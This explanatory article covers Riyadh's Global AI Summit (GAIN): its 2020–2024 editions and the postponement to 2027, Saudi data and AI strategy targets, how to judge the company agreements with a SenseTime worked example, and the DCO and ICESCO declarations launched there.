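# The Global AI Summit in Riyadh (GAIN Summit): editions, speakers, agreements and declarations

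## What the summit is, who runs it and when it has been held

The Global AI Summit (GAIN Summit) is an international conference on artificial intelligence in Riyadh. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body in charge of Saudi Arabia's data and AI policy, hosts it. Ministers, technology executives, researchers and investors speak at the summit, and SDAIA uses it to announce strategies, company agreements and declarations. It was held in 2020, 2022 and 2024. A fourth edition was due in September 2026, but SDAIA has moved it to September 2027. Most of the public record comes from SDAIA or from Saudi newspapers that carry its statements, so the source of each claim matters.

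The GAIN Summit is separate from the Global AI Show and DeepFest, two other Riyadh events with similar names or audiences. DeepFest ran alongside the LEAP technology fair in September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026). The Future Investment Initiative, where SDAIA first announced the AI summit, is an investment conference with its own organiser, the FII Institute.

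### Why a data authority hosts a summit

A royal decree created SDAIA in August 2019, about two months before it announced the summit, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to host Global AI Summit in 2020* (2019). The Global AI Summit's *Summit Program* for the first edition describes SDAIA's three arms. The National Data Management Office regulates data, the National Information Center runs the government's data infrastructure and cloud services, and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence carries out the national AI strategy.

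Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board. In 2020 the board reported to the prime minister, and the crown prince was deputy prime minister. By the third edition, SDAIA's *Saudi Arabia's landmark Global AI Summit to address harnessing AI* (2024) listed him as both prime minister and chairman. If the board still reports to the prime minister, it reports to its own chairman. Oxford Business Group's *Smart moves*, a survey of the Saudi technology sector, places SDAIA under the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), which is hard to reconcile with SDAIA's statement that it reports directly to the highest authority in the kingdom. Either way, the summit's host is a state body headed by the crown prince, so its account of the summit is not independent.

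SDAIA set out its reasons for hosting the summit in its *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020). The first of the strategy's six objectives is to make Saudi Arabia a global hub for data and AI, and SDAIA argued that a hub needs "a solid presence on the global landscape". It saw international events as one way to gain that presence and counted them among the country's natural advantages, along with a young population and the money of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund. The strategy also depends on foreign companies, investors and specialists coming to the kingdom, and a conference is an obvious place to court them.

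The summit is therefore a policy measure in its own right. *Global AI Summit* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, classes it as a non-binding policy initiative of the type "major events". By the strategy's logic, a summit achieves part of its purpose by attracting attention, which is much easier than changing what companies or governments do.

### The calendar

| Edition | Dates | Format | Theme and programme |
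|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21–22 October 2020 | Online, run from Riyadh | "AI for the Good of Humanity"; four tracks |
| Second | 13–15 September 2022 | In person, Riyadh | Same theme; "AI Now, AI Next, AI Never" |
| Third | 10–12 September 2024 | In person, Riyadh | Same theme; "Now, Next and Never" |
| Fourth | 7–9 September 2027, moved from 15–17 September 2026 | Planned for Riyadh | Still under consultation |

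### 2020: an online summit in Saudi Arabia's G20 year

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, announced the first summit in October 2019. It was planned for 30 and 31 March 2020 at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center and the Ritz Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Because of Covid-19, it was postponed to 7 and 8 October and moved online, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to host global artificial intelligence summit in October* (2020) reported. It was then postponed by another two weeks. Sharma's *Global AI Summit to be held online due to Covid-19* gave the final dates of 21 and 22 October, and a copy of the programme stamped 2 October lists the same dates. Neither newspaper gave a reason for the last change.

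The event was reduced to two afternoons of four hours each. The first afternoon covered "the new normal" after the pandemic and AI in government, and the second covered the governance of AI and its future. Each of these four tracks had a panel discussion at or near the start, followed by a ten-minute "vision talk", fifteen minutes for "disruptors" with new ideas, and a longer town hall. One panel discussed how to put the G20's AI principles into practice, and one talk covered a hypothetical international regime for AI. The organisers also set aside five minutes each day for "breaking announcements". Some guests attended in Riyadh, judging by the AFP photographs in Arab News' *At Global AI Summit, Saudi Arabia launches new policy, signs tech agreements* (2020), which also covers agreements with Huawei, Alibaba and IBM.

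Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency that year, and the organisers described the summit as "anchored" in the presidency and as an imperative of its digital economy agenda. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches strategy to become global AI leader* (2020) named the G20 Saudi Secretariat as a joint organiser with SDAIA, whereas Alyusuf (2020), in *MBS calls on all dreamers to join KSA to shape the future*, named SDAIA alone. Even if the secretariat was a joint organiser, the summit would still have been a Saudi conference rather than a meeting of the G20's members, because the secretariat was Saudi Arabia's own office for its presidency.

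### The national strategy and its targets

The main event of the first day was the launch of the National Strategy for Data and AI, which King Salman had adopted before the summit opened. Alghamdi presented the strategy in a speech on the crown prince's behalf.

The strategy runs in phases. Saudi Arabia was to deal with its own national priorities by 2025, build an advantage in selected niches by 2030, and become a leading exporter of data and AI products after that. SDAIA chose five sectors to start with: education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility. In his speech Alghamdi gave four targets for 2030:

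- a place among the top 15 nations in AI;
- 20,000 trained data and AI specialists and experts;
- 300 active data and AI startups;
- $20 billion of investment.

The written strategy is more detailed than Alghamdi's summary. SDAIA split the 20,000 into about 15,000 local specialists and about 5,000 experts, and the $20 billion investment into SAR 30 billion from abroad and SAR 45 billion from Saudi sources. It also set targets that the summary left out, such as basic training in data and AI for about 40% of the workforce and a place among the top ten countries for open data. The National's *Saudi Arabia unveils National Strategy for Data and AI* led with the top-15 target, but the strategy's list does not include it. That target comes from the speech, and Alghamdi did not name the ranking that would be used to judge it.

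Saudi Arabia has already reached its 2030 target of a top-15 place on one well-known ranking. It came 14th of 83 countries in the 2024 Global AI Index from Tortoise, a British media company, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Saudi Arabia ranks 14th in Global AI Index, 1st in Arab world* (2024). Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia leads world in public sector AI adoption* noted that it had previously ranked 31st. The kingdom's best result was first place for government strategy, a category that, judging by its name, rewards plans, although it also came seventh for its commercial ecosystem. Its overall rank is only one place inside the target, with several years left until 2030.

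Fast Company Middle East later attributed the 14th place to the 2025 index, which looks like the same result under a newer date. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th worldwide in AI sector growth, leads Arab nations* (2025) reports a rank for how fast the AI sector is growing, not an overall rank, and it has no bearing on the target.

By its own count, SDAIA had trained 14,495 specialists and experts by 2026, almost three quarters of the target, according to the Saudi Press Agency's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI*. Indiplomacy gave a lower figure, more than 11,000, which may be older. SDAIA's strategy called for 15,000 specialists "in workforce", but its training figures count people who took part in its programmes. They do not show how many went on to work in the field or how much they had learned.

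The investment target of SAR 75 billion is the hardest to check, because the available figures measure other things. Indiplomacy put the funding secured by AI companies at about $9.1 billion. The communications ministry, MCIT, reported more than SAR 56.2 billion, or about $15 billion, of investment in data centres and digital infrastructure, with data-centre capacity rising from 68 megawatts in 2021 to over 467 in early 2026. The two sums cannot simply be added, because they may overlap and digital infrastructure includes a good deal that is not AI. MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026) also cites a World Bank report that puts the kingdom among the top ten countries for private AI investment, but that ranking does not give the total invested. These figures are not enough to tell whether Saudi Arabia is on course to meet the target as the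 strategy defines it.

### 2022 and 2024: "Now, Next, Never"

SDAIA originally planned to hold the summit every year. Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia to launch Global AI Summit on March* (2019) called it "an annual global forum", SDAIA's strategy used the word "annual", and Alghamdi repeated it from the podium in 2020. No edition was held in 2021. The summit became biennial, apparently without any announcement of the change, with the second edition in September 2022 and the third in September 2024. The original plan for 2026 would have kept the same interval.

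For the second edition, SDAIA kept the 2020 theme but dropped the four tracks. SDAIA's *The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Announces Program for 2nd Global AI Summit* (2022) described a plenary session and moderated discussions under three headings, AI Now, AI Next and AI Never, but did not define them. "Now" probably covers what AI already does, "Next" what it may soon do, and "Never" what people should not let it do. The agenda fits this reading reasonably well, since speakers were to discuss uses in energy, decarbonisation and healthcare, as well as ethics and policies to prevent the exploitation of AI. Panels mixed experts from the public and private sectors, and one session dealt with AI's effect on young people. SDAIA also promised partnership announcements at the summit. One result was the Riyadh AI Call for Action, a declaration by the member states of the Digital Cooperation Organization.

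The third edition kept the three headings but was planned on a much larger scale. At a press conference just before it opened, Alghamdi promised 150 sessions over three days, compared with eight hours of programme in 2020. The sessions were to cover generative AI, the uses of big data and ways to invest in it, training, technical infrastructure, and ethics and governance. Asharq Al-Awsat's *GAIN Summit in Riyadh to Showcase Global Experiences on AI Use* described a further strand on what business leaders need to understand about AI. SDAIA also planned an International AI Olympiad, with competitors from 25 countries, and a consultation on AI governance with the United Nations and ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organisation. At the summit, ICESCO and SDAIA launched the Riyadh Charter, a text on AI for the Islamic world.

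The name GAIN came into use between these two editions. SDAIA's release of September 2022 used only "2nd Global AI Summit", but by September 2024 SDAIA was using both "Global AI Summit (GAIN)" and "GAIN Summit". This may explain why the OECD's database gives the summit's original-language name as "GAIN Summit" and its start year as 2024, which leaves out the first two editions.

### The fourth edition and the move to 2027

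On 13 November 2025 SDAIA announced that the fourth summit would run from 15 to 17 September 2026, again under the crown prince's patronage (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit*, 2025). It was to be held at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026*, 2025), which SDAIA had also booked for March 2020.

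In March 2026 the summit had its own pavilion at MWC Barcelona, a large technology trade fair. GCC Business News' *GAIN showcases Saudi Arabia’s AI vision at MWC Barcelona 2026* (2026) described SDAIA as organising the summit "in partnership with HUMAIN". HUMAIN is an AI company launched in May 2025 and backed by the PIF, the state's investment fund. Its business is meant to cover data centres, cloud services, AI models and applications. The article did not specify what HUMAIN would contribute to the summit, but the partnership means visitors would deal with both a company that sells AI services and SDAIA, which regulates the country's data.

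On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the opening, SDAIA postponed the event to 7–9 September 2027. It said the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more consultation on the programme because AI was developing so quickly (Arab News, *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027*, 2026). SDAIA added that the extra time would help the summit produce meaningful outcomes and recommendations. It did not name the partners, which makes the explanation difficult to check. The full year's delay is also a little surprising, since a programme settled in 2027 will face the same problem of AI developing quickly.

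The obvious alternative explanation is the war in the region. Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues (2026), in *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks*, reported for Reuters on 19 October that the Future Investment Initiative would not go ahead that month. In the preceding weeks, Yemen's Houthi movement had struck targets across the kingdom, including Riyadh's international airport. On 23 October, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia postpones UN World Data Forum and Saudi Statistics Forum* (2026) reported that those two events had also moved to 2027. The investment conference is now scheduled for late October 2027, and Xinhua's *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027* (2026) attributed its postponement to regional tensions.

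SDAIA has given no such reason for GAIN, and its announcement came more than ten weeks before the October postponements. The US-Israeli war with Iran had already disrupted Gulf conferences earlier in the year, mostly in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, so nervous partners may have contributed to the delay. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) reported that SDAIA was hosting international delegations in Riyadh for a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in the same week first set aside for GAIN.

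## How to tell what the company agreements amounted to

SDAIA's own totals suggest that the summit generates more business each time, but readers can't check them against its press releases because SDAIA named only a few of the deals in each one. SDAIA's *The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022) reports that participants signed more than 40 partnerships and memoranda of understanding that year. Its *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action* (2024) reports over 80 agreements and memoranda, plus over 25 "launches and announcements".

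A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of intent to cooperate, and it usually creates no enforceable duty. If SDAIA adds MoUs to investments, product releases and training schemes, the total has no clear unit. Middle East AI News' *SCAI invests in $207 SenseTime JV; Aramco's $250m Global AI Corridor* (2022) also estimated about 40 announcements at the 2022 summit, a figure that covered "initiatives, partnerships and other agreements". The 16 it described included a joint venture worth hundreds of millions of riyals, a speech-to-text program, two innovation contests and the Saudi electricity company's plan to explore uses of AI.

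Several of the 16 agreements involved only Saudi organisations, which presumably could have signed them without the summit. The same was true of some agreements in 2024. SDAIA's *Global AI Summit 2024 continued to transform data and AI landscape* (2024) lists among the "landmark" deals a partnership between SDAIA and the Ministry of Tourism, which are both part of the Saudi government. The number of agreements doubled between the two editions, but that does not show whether their total value rose or fell.

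### Five checks

It is more useful to take deals one at a time and apply five checks in order.

1. Find the other party's own statement. SDAIA's releases are not always reliable on detail. On 13 September 2024 it reported an MoU with Microsoft for a centre of excellence in generative AI, and a day later it attributed such a centre to IBM. Both companies may have agreed to one, but a mix-up seems more likely.
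2. Classify the instrument. An investment or a purchase contract commits somebody to pay, and an MoU usually does not. A product release is easy to verify, because customers can either use the product or not. A training scheme depends on how many people finish it.
3. Check the currency and the sum, and what the sum covers. At the 2020 summit a Huawei executive spoke of spending $100 billion on 5G, AI and cloud computing over five years, as Sharma, in *Saudi Arabia signs deals with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei*, reported. In context this was almost certainly Huawei's budget for the whole company, not money for Saudi Arabia.
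4. Ask whether the parties made the deal before the summit. If they did, the summit gave it publicity but did not bring it about.
5. Look for later evidence of delivery, such as audited accounts, a working product or a count of graduates. A second MoU between the same parties is much weaker evidence, since it mainly shows that they are still on good terms.

### A worked example: SenseTime

On the first day of the 2022 summit, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), a subsidiary of the PIF, announced a 776-million-riyal investment in a joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese company known for computer vision, including facial recognition. SCAI (2022) promised that the venture, SenseTime MEA, would build an AI lab, create highly skilled jobs for Saudis and develop products for smart cities, healthcare and education.

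SenseTime is listed in Hong Kong and publishes audited accounts, so its description of the deal is easy to find. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a joint venture agreement with an unnamed Saudi sovereign wealth fund, clearly the PIF. A SenseTime subsidiary received 51 ordinary shares in the venture, and the fund received 49 convertible preferred shares. This is an investment, which is a much firmer commitment than an MoU.

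The investment also has some features of a loan. In certain events, the fund can use a put option to make SenseTime's subsidiary buy back the fund's shares, with a preferential dividend rate of 8%. One such event seems to be a missed deadline. Biometric Update's *SenseTime wins deals in Saudi Arabia in return for investment*, citing the Financial Times, reported that SenseTime must buy SCAI out if the venture has not found a buyer or gone public within seven years. The seven years would end in 2028 or 2029, depending on when they began. SenseTime records the fund's shares as a liability.

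Arab News' *Saudi PIF’s SCAI to invest $776m to boost AI in Kingdom* (2022) misreported the sum by printing the riyal figure with a dollar sign. Saudi Arabia pegs its currency at 3.75 riyals to the dollar, so 776 million riyals is about $207 million, and the printed figure was almost four times that. SenseTime's accounts confirm the smaller number, showing a first payment of $155 million and a second of $52 million, for a total of $207 million. The second payment was due only when certain conditions were met. The fund paid nothing more in 2025, and it is unclear whether it had paid the $52 million in an earlier year.

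The deal to create SenseTime MEA also predates the 2022 summit. The two sides signed the joint venture agreement on 22 September 2021, almost a year before SCAI's announcement. *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime Partners With Saudi Arabia’s SCAI* (Liao, 2022) also dates the venture's formation by SenseTime and the PIF to the end of 2021. SCAI's chief executive nevertheless spoke of "today's agreement". SCAI may have been taking over the PIF's role in the venture that day, but it did not say so in its announcement.

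There is good evidence that the venture went on to do business. SenseTime won a contract with Neom, the planned Saudi megacity, and SenseTime MEA worked on a project that uses AI to monitor the Red Sea's ecosystem. In November 2025 SenseTime MEA agreed to open a joint AI innovation centre with King Saud University in Riyadh, and SenseTime said the venture was building a cluster of AI processors to support the centre and other clients. SenseTime reported in its 2025 results that it had launched a computing cluster in Saudi Arabia, probably the same one. SCAI is now part of HUMAIN, according to Middle East AI News' *King Saud University, SenseTime MEA launch AI innovation centre*.

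At the end of 2025 SenseTime valued the fund's stake at RMB 1.23 billion, or roughly $174 million at the exchange rate in its accounts. That figure comes from a valuation model rather than a sale. The other promises are harder to judge, because SCAI gave no number for the jobs and it is unclear whether the university centre is the lab it had in mind in 2022.

### The 2020 memoranda

The first summit's company deals were much vaguer. SDAIA or its National Center for Artificial Intelligence signed an MoU with each of three companies, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and IBM. MEED, a Middle East business publication, reported the terms of the two Chinese ones:

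- Huawei would help the centre train Saudi engineers and students and work on AI for the Arabic language. The two would also "explore" a platform for adapting technology to local needs.
- Alibaba Cloud would develop AI products with SDAIA for safety and security, transport, urban planning, energy, education and health, and Saudi cities would use its AI platform to manage their services.

IBM's MoU was about finding uses for AI in industries such as healthcare and energy. An IBM vice-president told Sharma that it was "just an extension of our already strong ties with the kingdom". This settles three of the checks, because IBM confirms the deal, calls it an MoU and places it within a relationship that predates the summit.

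Press accounts of these deals mention no budgets, deadlines or numbers of trainees, so it is unclear what would count as delivery. Two of the relationships lasted. IBM signed a further agreement in 2022 to use AI in carbon capture and industry, starting with a project with the energy ministry to map and reduce emissions. It signed another agreement in 2024. Huawei signed a new MoU in 2024, which again included a promise to train people in AI. It is unconfirmed whether Huawei trained anyone under the first MoU, or whether any Saudi city adopted Alibaba's platform because of its deal. This does not mean that the projects failed, since companies rarely publish results for programmes of this kind.

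### Two promises from 2022 that fall due in 2027

Elevate is one of the summit's few company deals with both a number and a deadline. SDAIA and Google Cloud announced it on 15 September 2022 as a free training programme for 25,000 women over five years. According to SDAIA (2022), 70% of the places are on a non-technical track for "Cloud Business Enthusiast", and the other 30% are for future data engineers, cloud architects, machine-learning engineers and data scientists. That works out at about 17,500 women in non-technical training and 7,500 in technical training.

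The programme is also open to women worldwide, so its graduates do not necessarily count towards Saudi Arabia's national target for AI specialists. The number of women who have enrolled or finished so far is unconfirmed. The five years end on 15 September 2027, less than a week after the rescheduled fourth summit closes, which gives SDAIA an obvious occasion to publish the result. The most useful figure would be the number of women who completed each track, because registrations for a free online course can greatly overstate how many people learn from it. SDAIA also hoped to raise the proportion of women working in the field, and measuring that would require tracking graduates' employment.

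The Global AI Corridor was a project of Aramco, the state oil company, rather than SDAIA, and Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, launched it in his speech at the summit. Arab News' *Saudi Aramco launches ‘Global AI Corridor’ to boost local ecosystem* (2022) listed its parts as an "AI Delivery Factory", an academy, a studio for startups and research laboratories. According to Wagdy, in *Global AI Corridor deal with Saudi Aramco worth $250mln*, the chief executive of Aramco's partner, the Californian AI company Beyond Limits, said in a television interview that the deal was worth $250 million and would run for five years. Arab News' *Saudi Aramco inks $250m deal with US-based Beyond Limits* (2022) later described a signed agreement "valued at" that sum. A signed agreement is firmer than an MoU, but it is not clear how much of the $250 million Aramco had committed to pay.

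At the time, Fast Company Middle East described the Corridor as in the early stages of development. A later profile by IMD, a business school, mentions it as one of the ways Aramco has invested in digital skills in Saudi Arabia. But the profile has no figures for the Corridor's spending, graduates or startups, and no other public record of its progress has turned up. Beyond Limits returned to the summit in 2024 to sign an MoU with SCAI on using AI in "strategic sectors" (SCAI, 2024). That shows continued interest in the company, but the MoU was with a different Saudi partner and doesn't indicate whether the Corridor was built.

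### 2024: ALLaM and the Nvidia data centre

Several of the main company announcements at the third summit concerned ALLaM, SDAIA's large language model for Arabic.

Microsoft's deal consisted of the MoU for a joint centre of excellence focused on Arabic language models and a plan to make ALLaM generally available on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone with an Azure account can check whether ALLaM is available there, although a listing would not show how many customers use it. IBM agreed with SDAIA to host ALLaM and IBM's own AI platform, watsonx, on Deem, the Saudi government's cloud. Outsiders will find that harder to verify because the intended users are government agencies. Delivery of the joint centre and the Deem service is unconfirmed.

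Nvidia's announcement was the most ambitious. The company would help developers build applications with ALLaM, and it was planning with SDAIA to expand the authority's supercomputer into one of the largest high-performance data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The opening-day announcement on Zawya contained no price, completion date or number of chips, and SDAIA later listed the deal among its MoUs. The plan depended on the US government, which controls exports of advanced chips.

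Washington has since approved some chip exports. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treated these approvals as a model for other countries that want to build on American AI technology. But the later evidence concerns a different Saudi buyer, as Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) announced a deal with HUMAIN, not SDAIA. Counting HUMAIN's Nvidia systems as delivery of the 2024 plan would be a mistake unless SDAIA or Nvidia connects the two. HUMAIN may have taken over the state's ambitions in this area, but SDAIA's own Blackwell data centre remains unconfirmed.

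Huawei's MoU was more modest. SDAIA's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity* (2024) lists a training programme in AI and communications technology and a joint campaign to introduce the public to AI through publications, social media and events, with no mention of ALLaM. A promotional campaign is easy to deliver, and SDAIA attached no target to the training, so the MoU commits Huawei to very little. Its results are unconfirmed. Dell, Oracle and the education company Pearson also signed MoUs on training.

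### American and Chinese partners

SDAIA and other Saudi bodies have signed agreements with both American and Chinese companies at every edition. The main deals named in public shifted towards American companies.

| Summit | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | IBM | Huawei, Alibaba Cloud |
| 2022 | IBM, Google Cloud, Beyond Limits | SenseTime |
| 2024 | Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Oracle, Beyond Limits | Huawei |

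The table covers only a few of the 80 or more agreements in 2024, and SDAIA had reason to publicise the most famous names. The agreements were also more evenly balanced by value than by number, at least in 2022, when the SenseTime venture ($207 million) and the Beyond Limits deal ($250 million) were of similar size.

The change in the partners' roles is more revealing. In 2020 Huawei's MoU included work on Arabic-language AI. In 2024 the announced work on SDAIA's Arabic model went to Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, while Huawei's role was training and publicity. SDAIA has not explained the change. Access to American chips is a plausible reason, since a government that wants Nvidia's best hardware has to avoid worrying the US government. There were also reasons to keep working with Chinese companies. Biometric Update reported that a venture capitalist had told the Financial Times that Chinese companies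 were more willing than American or European ones to transfer intellectual property.

Saudi companies have moved towards American partners but still make agreements with Chinese ones. In September 2026 HUMAIN presented an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. The same week, ByteDance's cloud business agreed to build infrastructure in Riyadh with the Saudi telecoms company Mobily, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

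Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that American companies still dominate the Saudi market. Amazon's cloud arm is building $5.3 billion of data centres there, while China's Tencent has invested $150 million so far. To get export licences for advanced American chips, HUMAIN agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers, though it will offer customers Chinese open-source models. Many of the new Chinese deals were announced during the LEAP fair, in a year without a GAIN Summit.

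## How to read the declarations and the agreements with international bodies

The GAIN Summit's declarations are texts that organisations meeting there adopt or launch on their own behalf. The summit itself has no member states or treaty process. The two main declarations are the Riyadh AI Call for Action of 2022, from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), and the Riyadh Charter of 2024, from ICESCO and SDAIA. A large audience does not give these texts more force. ICESCO's *At the Global AI Summit* (2024) mentions guests from 100 countries at the charter's launch, but those guests heard an announcement and did not vote on it.

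Five questions are worth asking of any summit text:

1. Who adopted it? A host government can announce a declaration alone, which is much weaker than a decision by an organisation's members.
2. Does it bind anyone? Treaties create legal duties, usually after states ratify them. Declarations and charters rarely do.
3. What does it ask, and of whom? Anyone can check whether a government has published an ethics code. Nobody can really check whether it has "driven innovation".
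4. By when?
5. Who checks? Signatories who grade themselves have little reason to be strict.

### A Riyadh Declaration from a different event

Saudi Arabia announced the "Riyadh Declaration" on AI on 16 December 2024 at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN discussion forum that met in Riyadh that year, so it is not a GAIN Summit text. It is easy to confuse with the Call for Action because the headline of the press release presenting the Call for Action (DCO, 2022) included the phrase "Riyadh AI Declaration".

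The 2024 text uses the first person plural, as if the forum's participants were speaking together. But MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024) doesn't mention the forum adopting it, and the policy tracker entry *Riyadh Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Global Digital ID and Online Safety*, from Digital Policy Alert, lists Saudi Arabia as the only implementer. It is safest to read the text as the host's own declaration.

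The preamble of MCIT's *Riyadh Declaration* (2024) describes the document as "aspirational" and "not legally binding". The declaration covers digital identity and online safety as well as AI. One of its more concrete proposals, a measure of how many eligible people actively use a digital ID, has little to do with AI.

### The Riyadh AI Call for Action

Seven states, including Saudi Arabia, founded the DCO in 2020 to cooperate on the digital economy. Its members agreed to adopt the Call for Action after a ministerial roundtable at the summit on 13 September 2022, according to Arab News' *Global digital body DCO pledges during Riyadh summit to promote social prosperity* (2022). All 11 members signed: Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia.

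The declaration has seven "pillars". The DCO added seven areas of action and listed them in the same order, so each area seems to match one pillar, as follows.

| Pillar | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Close the digital divide | Give everyone the resources to become literate in AI |
| Empower underprivileged communities | Work with organisations on using AI to advance human rights |
| Promote digital development | Improve digital infrastructure |
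| Ensure fairness and non-discrimination | Adopt comprehensive ethical guidelines for AI |
| Drive innovation in AI | Develop AI projects that address global challenges |
| Combat climate change | Use AI to reduce human impact on the climate |
| Cooperate internationally | Set up multilateral work to make AI more accessible |

The governments therefore made these commitments themselves, which counts in the text's favour. But the DCO's announcement contains no deadlines, budgets or inspection procedure, and it describes what members will "push" to do. Some of the aims are also enormous, such as ending poverty and hunger, which Arab News' fuller wording includes in the second pillar. The third pillar includes financial support for national AI startups, which would be easy to verify if an amount were given.

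Ethical guidelines are the easiest commitment to check, but two signatories issued theirs before the summit or at about the same time. A list of national texts in ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) dates SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles to August 2022, a month before the summit, and Jordan's national code of AI ethics to September 2022. The Call for Action can hardly have caused either. Guidelines that other signatories adopted later would be better evidence of its effect, if those governments connect them to the declaration.

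### What the DCO has done since 2022

The DCO has kept using the Call for Action, which doesn't happen with many summit declarations. *Principles for Ethical AI* (DCO, 2025) describes the declaration as the DCO's reference for responsible AI and compares its pillars with widely accepted ethical principles. Fairness appears in most of the pillars, but the DCO found privacy only "partially implied" and accountability "implicit" in the requirements for monitoring and safeguards.

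The seven principles of 2025 cover both missing subjects, privacy and accountability, along with transparency, fairness, sustainability, social benefit and human oversight. They are also more specific than the pillars. Under accountability, for instance, organisations that build or use AI should name the people responsible for a system's results and keep testing it for faults. But the DCO describes the principles as guidance that each state can adapt to its circumstances, and says they are not meant to be restrictive.

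Several products followed the Call for Action. The AI Ethics Evaluator is meant to help governments and developers assess the ethical risks of an AI system. DCO's *Rights by Design* (2025), a report on human rights in AI systems, also builds on the Call for Action. The AI-REAL Toolkit is meant to help states prepare for AI.

By February 2026 the DCO had 16 members, having added Bangladesh, The Gambia, Ghana, Greece and Qatar. Their ministers met in Kuwait City and adopted the DCO's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026), which is about responsible AI but does not name the Call for Action. In it, they endorsed an Ethical AI Guidebook for policymakers, welcomed the deployment of the Evaluator, and reported that the AI-REAL web portal was operating in eight unnamed member states. They encouraged the other members to use the portal.

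Eight states out of 16 is probably the best evidence of uptake so far, but a working portal does not show that a government has changed a decision because of it. The DCO can be more precise about results when it has them. In the same declaration, ministers reported training for more than 5,000 small businesses run by women and over $21 million raised by startups in another programme. There is no comparable figure for AI laws or policies.

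The DCO's members plan to review progress on their four-year agenda in early 2027, in Pakistan. The review covers the DCO's general programme, so it may not deal with the 2022 commitments at all.

In July 2026 the DCO publicly launched the guidebook in Geneva at an event with SDAIA and the Riyadh-based International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE). DCO (2026) described it as based on both the 2025 principles and the Call for Action. The DCO's secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, argued at the event that "the world does not lack principles" and that governments lack the capacity to act on them, which fairly describes the problem with the 2022 text. The DCO has since given governments more practical advice, but it is unconfirmed whether any of the 11 signatories has passed a law or spent money because of the declaration.

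### The Riyadh Charter and its principles

ICESCO has 53 member states. Its Executive Council asked for a charter in December 2022, well before the third summit. The council was then considering an outline on "Artificial Intelligence and Metaverse" and told ICESCO to cover both subjects.

Experts held preliminary workshops in September 2023. ICESCO presented the project in May 2024 at the GAIN Assembly, a separate Riyadh meeting organised with SDAIA and the UN's advisory body on AI. A regional workshop in Muscat in July drew participants from 23 member states, and another in Rabat covered Africa and Latin America. The Rabat workshop ended on 30 August, 12 days before the launch, which left little time for African governments' comments to change the text. ICESCO credits SDAIA with helping to finalise the text.

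ICESCO's document of October 2024 describes four groups of principles:

- general principles of relevance, resilience and "precautionary prudence", which means introducing AI carefully to avoid unintended harm;
- principles for design, namely human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity;
- virtues for the people who build and use AI, such as wisdom, responsibility, competence and reliability;
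- principles for governance, including human control, accountability and compensation for people whom AI harms.

Most AI ethics codes set standards for systems or organisations, but ICESCO also says what virtues a developer should have.

ICESCO presents "truth and authenticity" as a new ethical standard that goes further than transparency. It calls for AI to add to human knowledge and protect the integrity of intellectual work. A program that discloses how it wrote a scientific paper could presumably still fail this standard if the paper were false or copied. The principle suits an organisation concerned with education and research, but ICESCO does not explain how a regulator would apply it.

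### How the charter draws on Islamic values

ICESCO argues on both religious and cultural grounds, describing Islam as a moral compass for the digital age and AI as a continuation of the Islamic world's scientific tradition. It wants AI to respect the central role of the family and schools to use AI to teach Islamic history and classical Arabic texts. It aims for what it calls a "local universal", meaning principles that come from one culture but make sense to everyone.

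The principles in ICESCO's charter are rather loosely linked to its values. The charter does not derive the principles from verses of the Quran or from the established aims of Islamic law, which Muslim ethicists often use for this purpose. Dignity, fairness and accountability also appear in secular codes. This overlap fits ICESCO's hope of talking to non-Muslim countries, but it makes the charter less distinctive than its name suggests.

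ICESCO justifies a new charter by arguing that existing ones treat their principles as universal and neglect local culture, are too abstract because they try to cover every sector, and do not separate public from private uses of AI. The first criticism has some merit, but the other two also apply to ICESCO's own work. "Wisdom" and "solidarity" are also abstract, and ICESCO's summary of the charter groups principles by systems, people and institutions rather than by public or private use.

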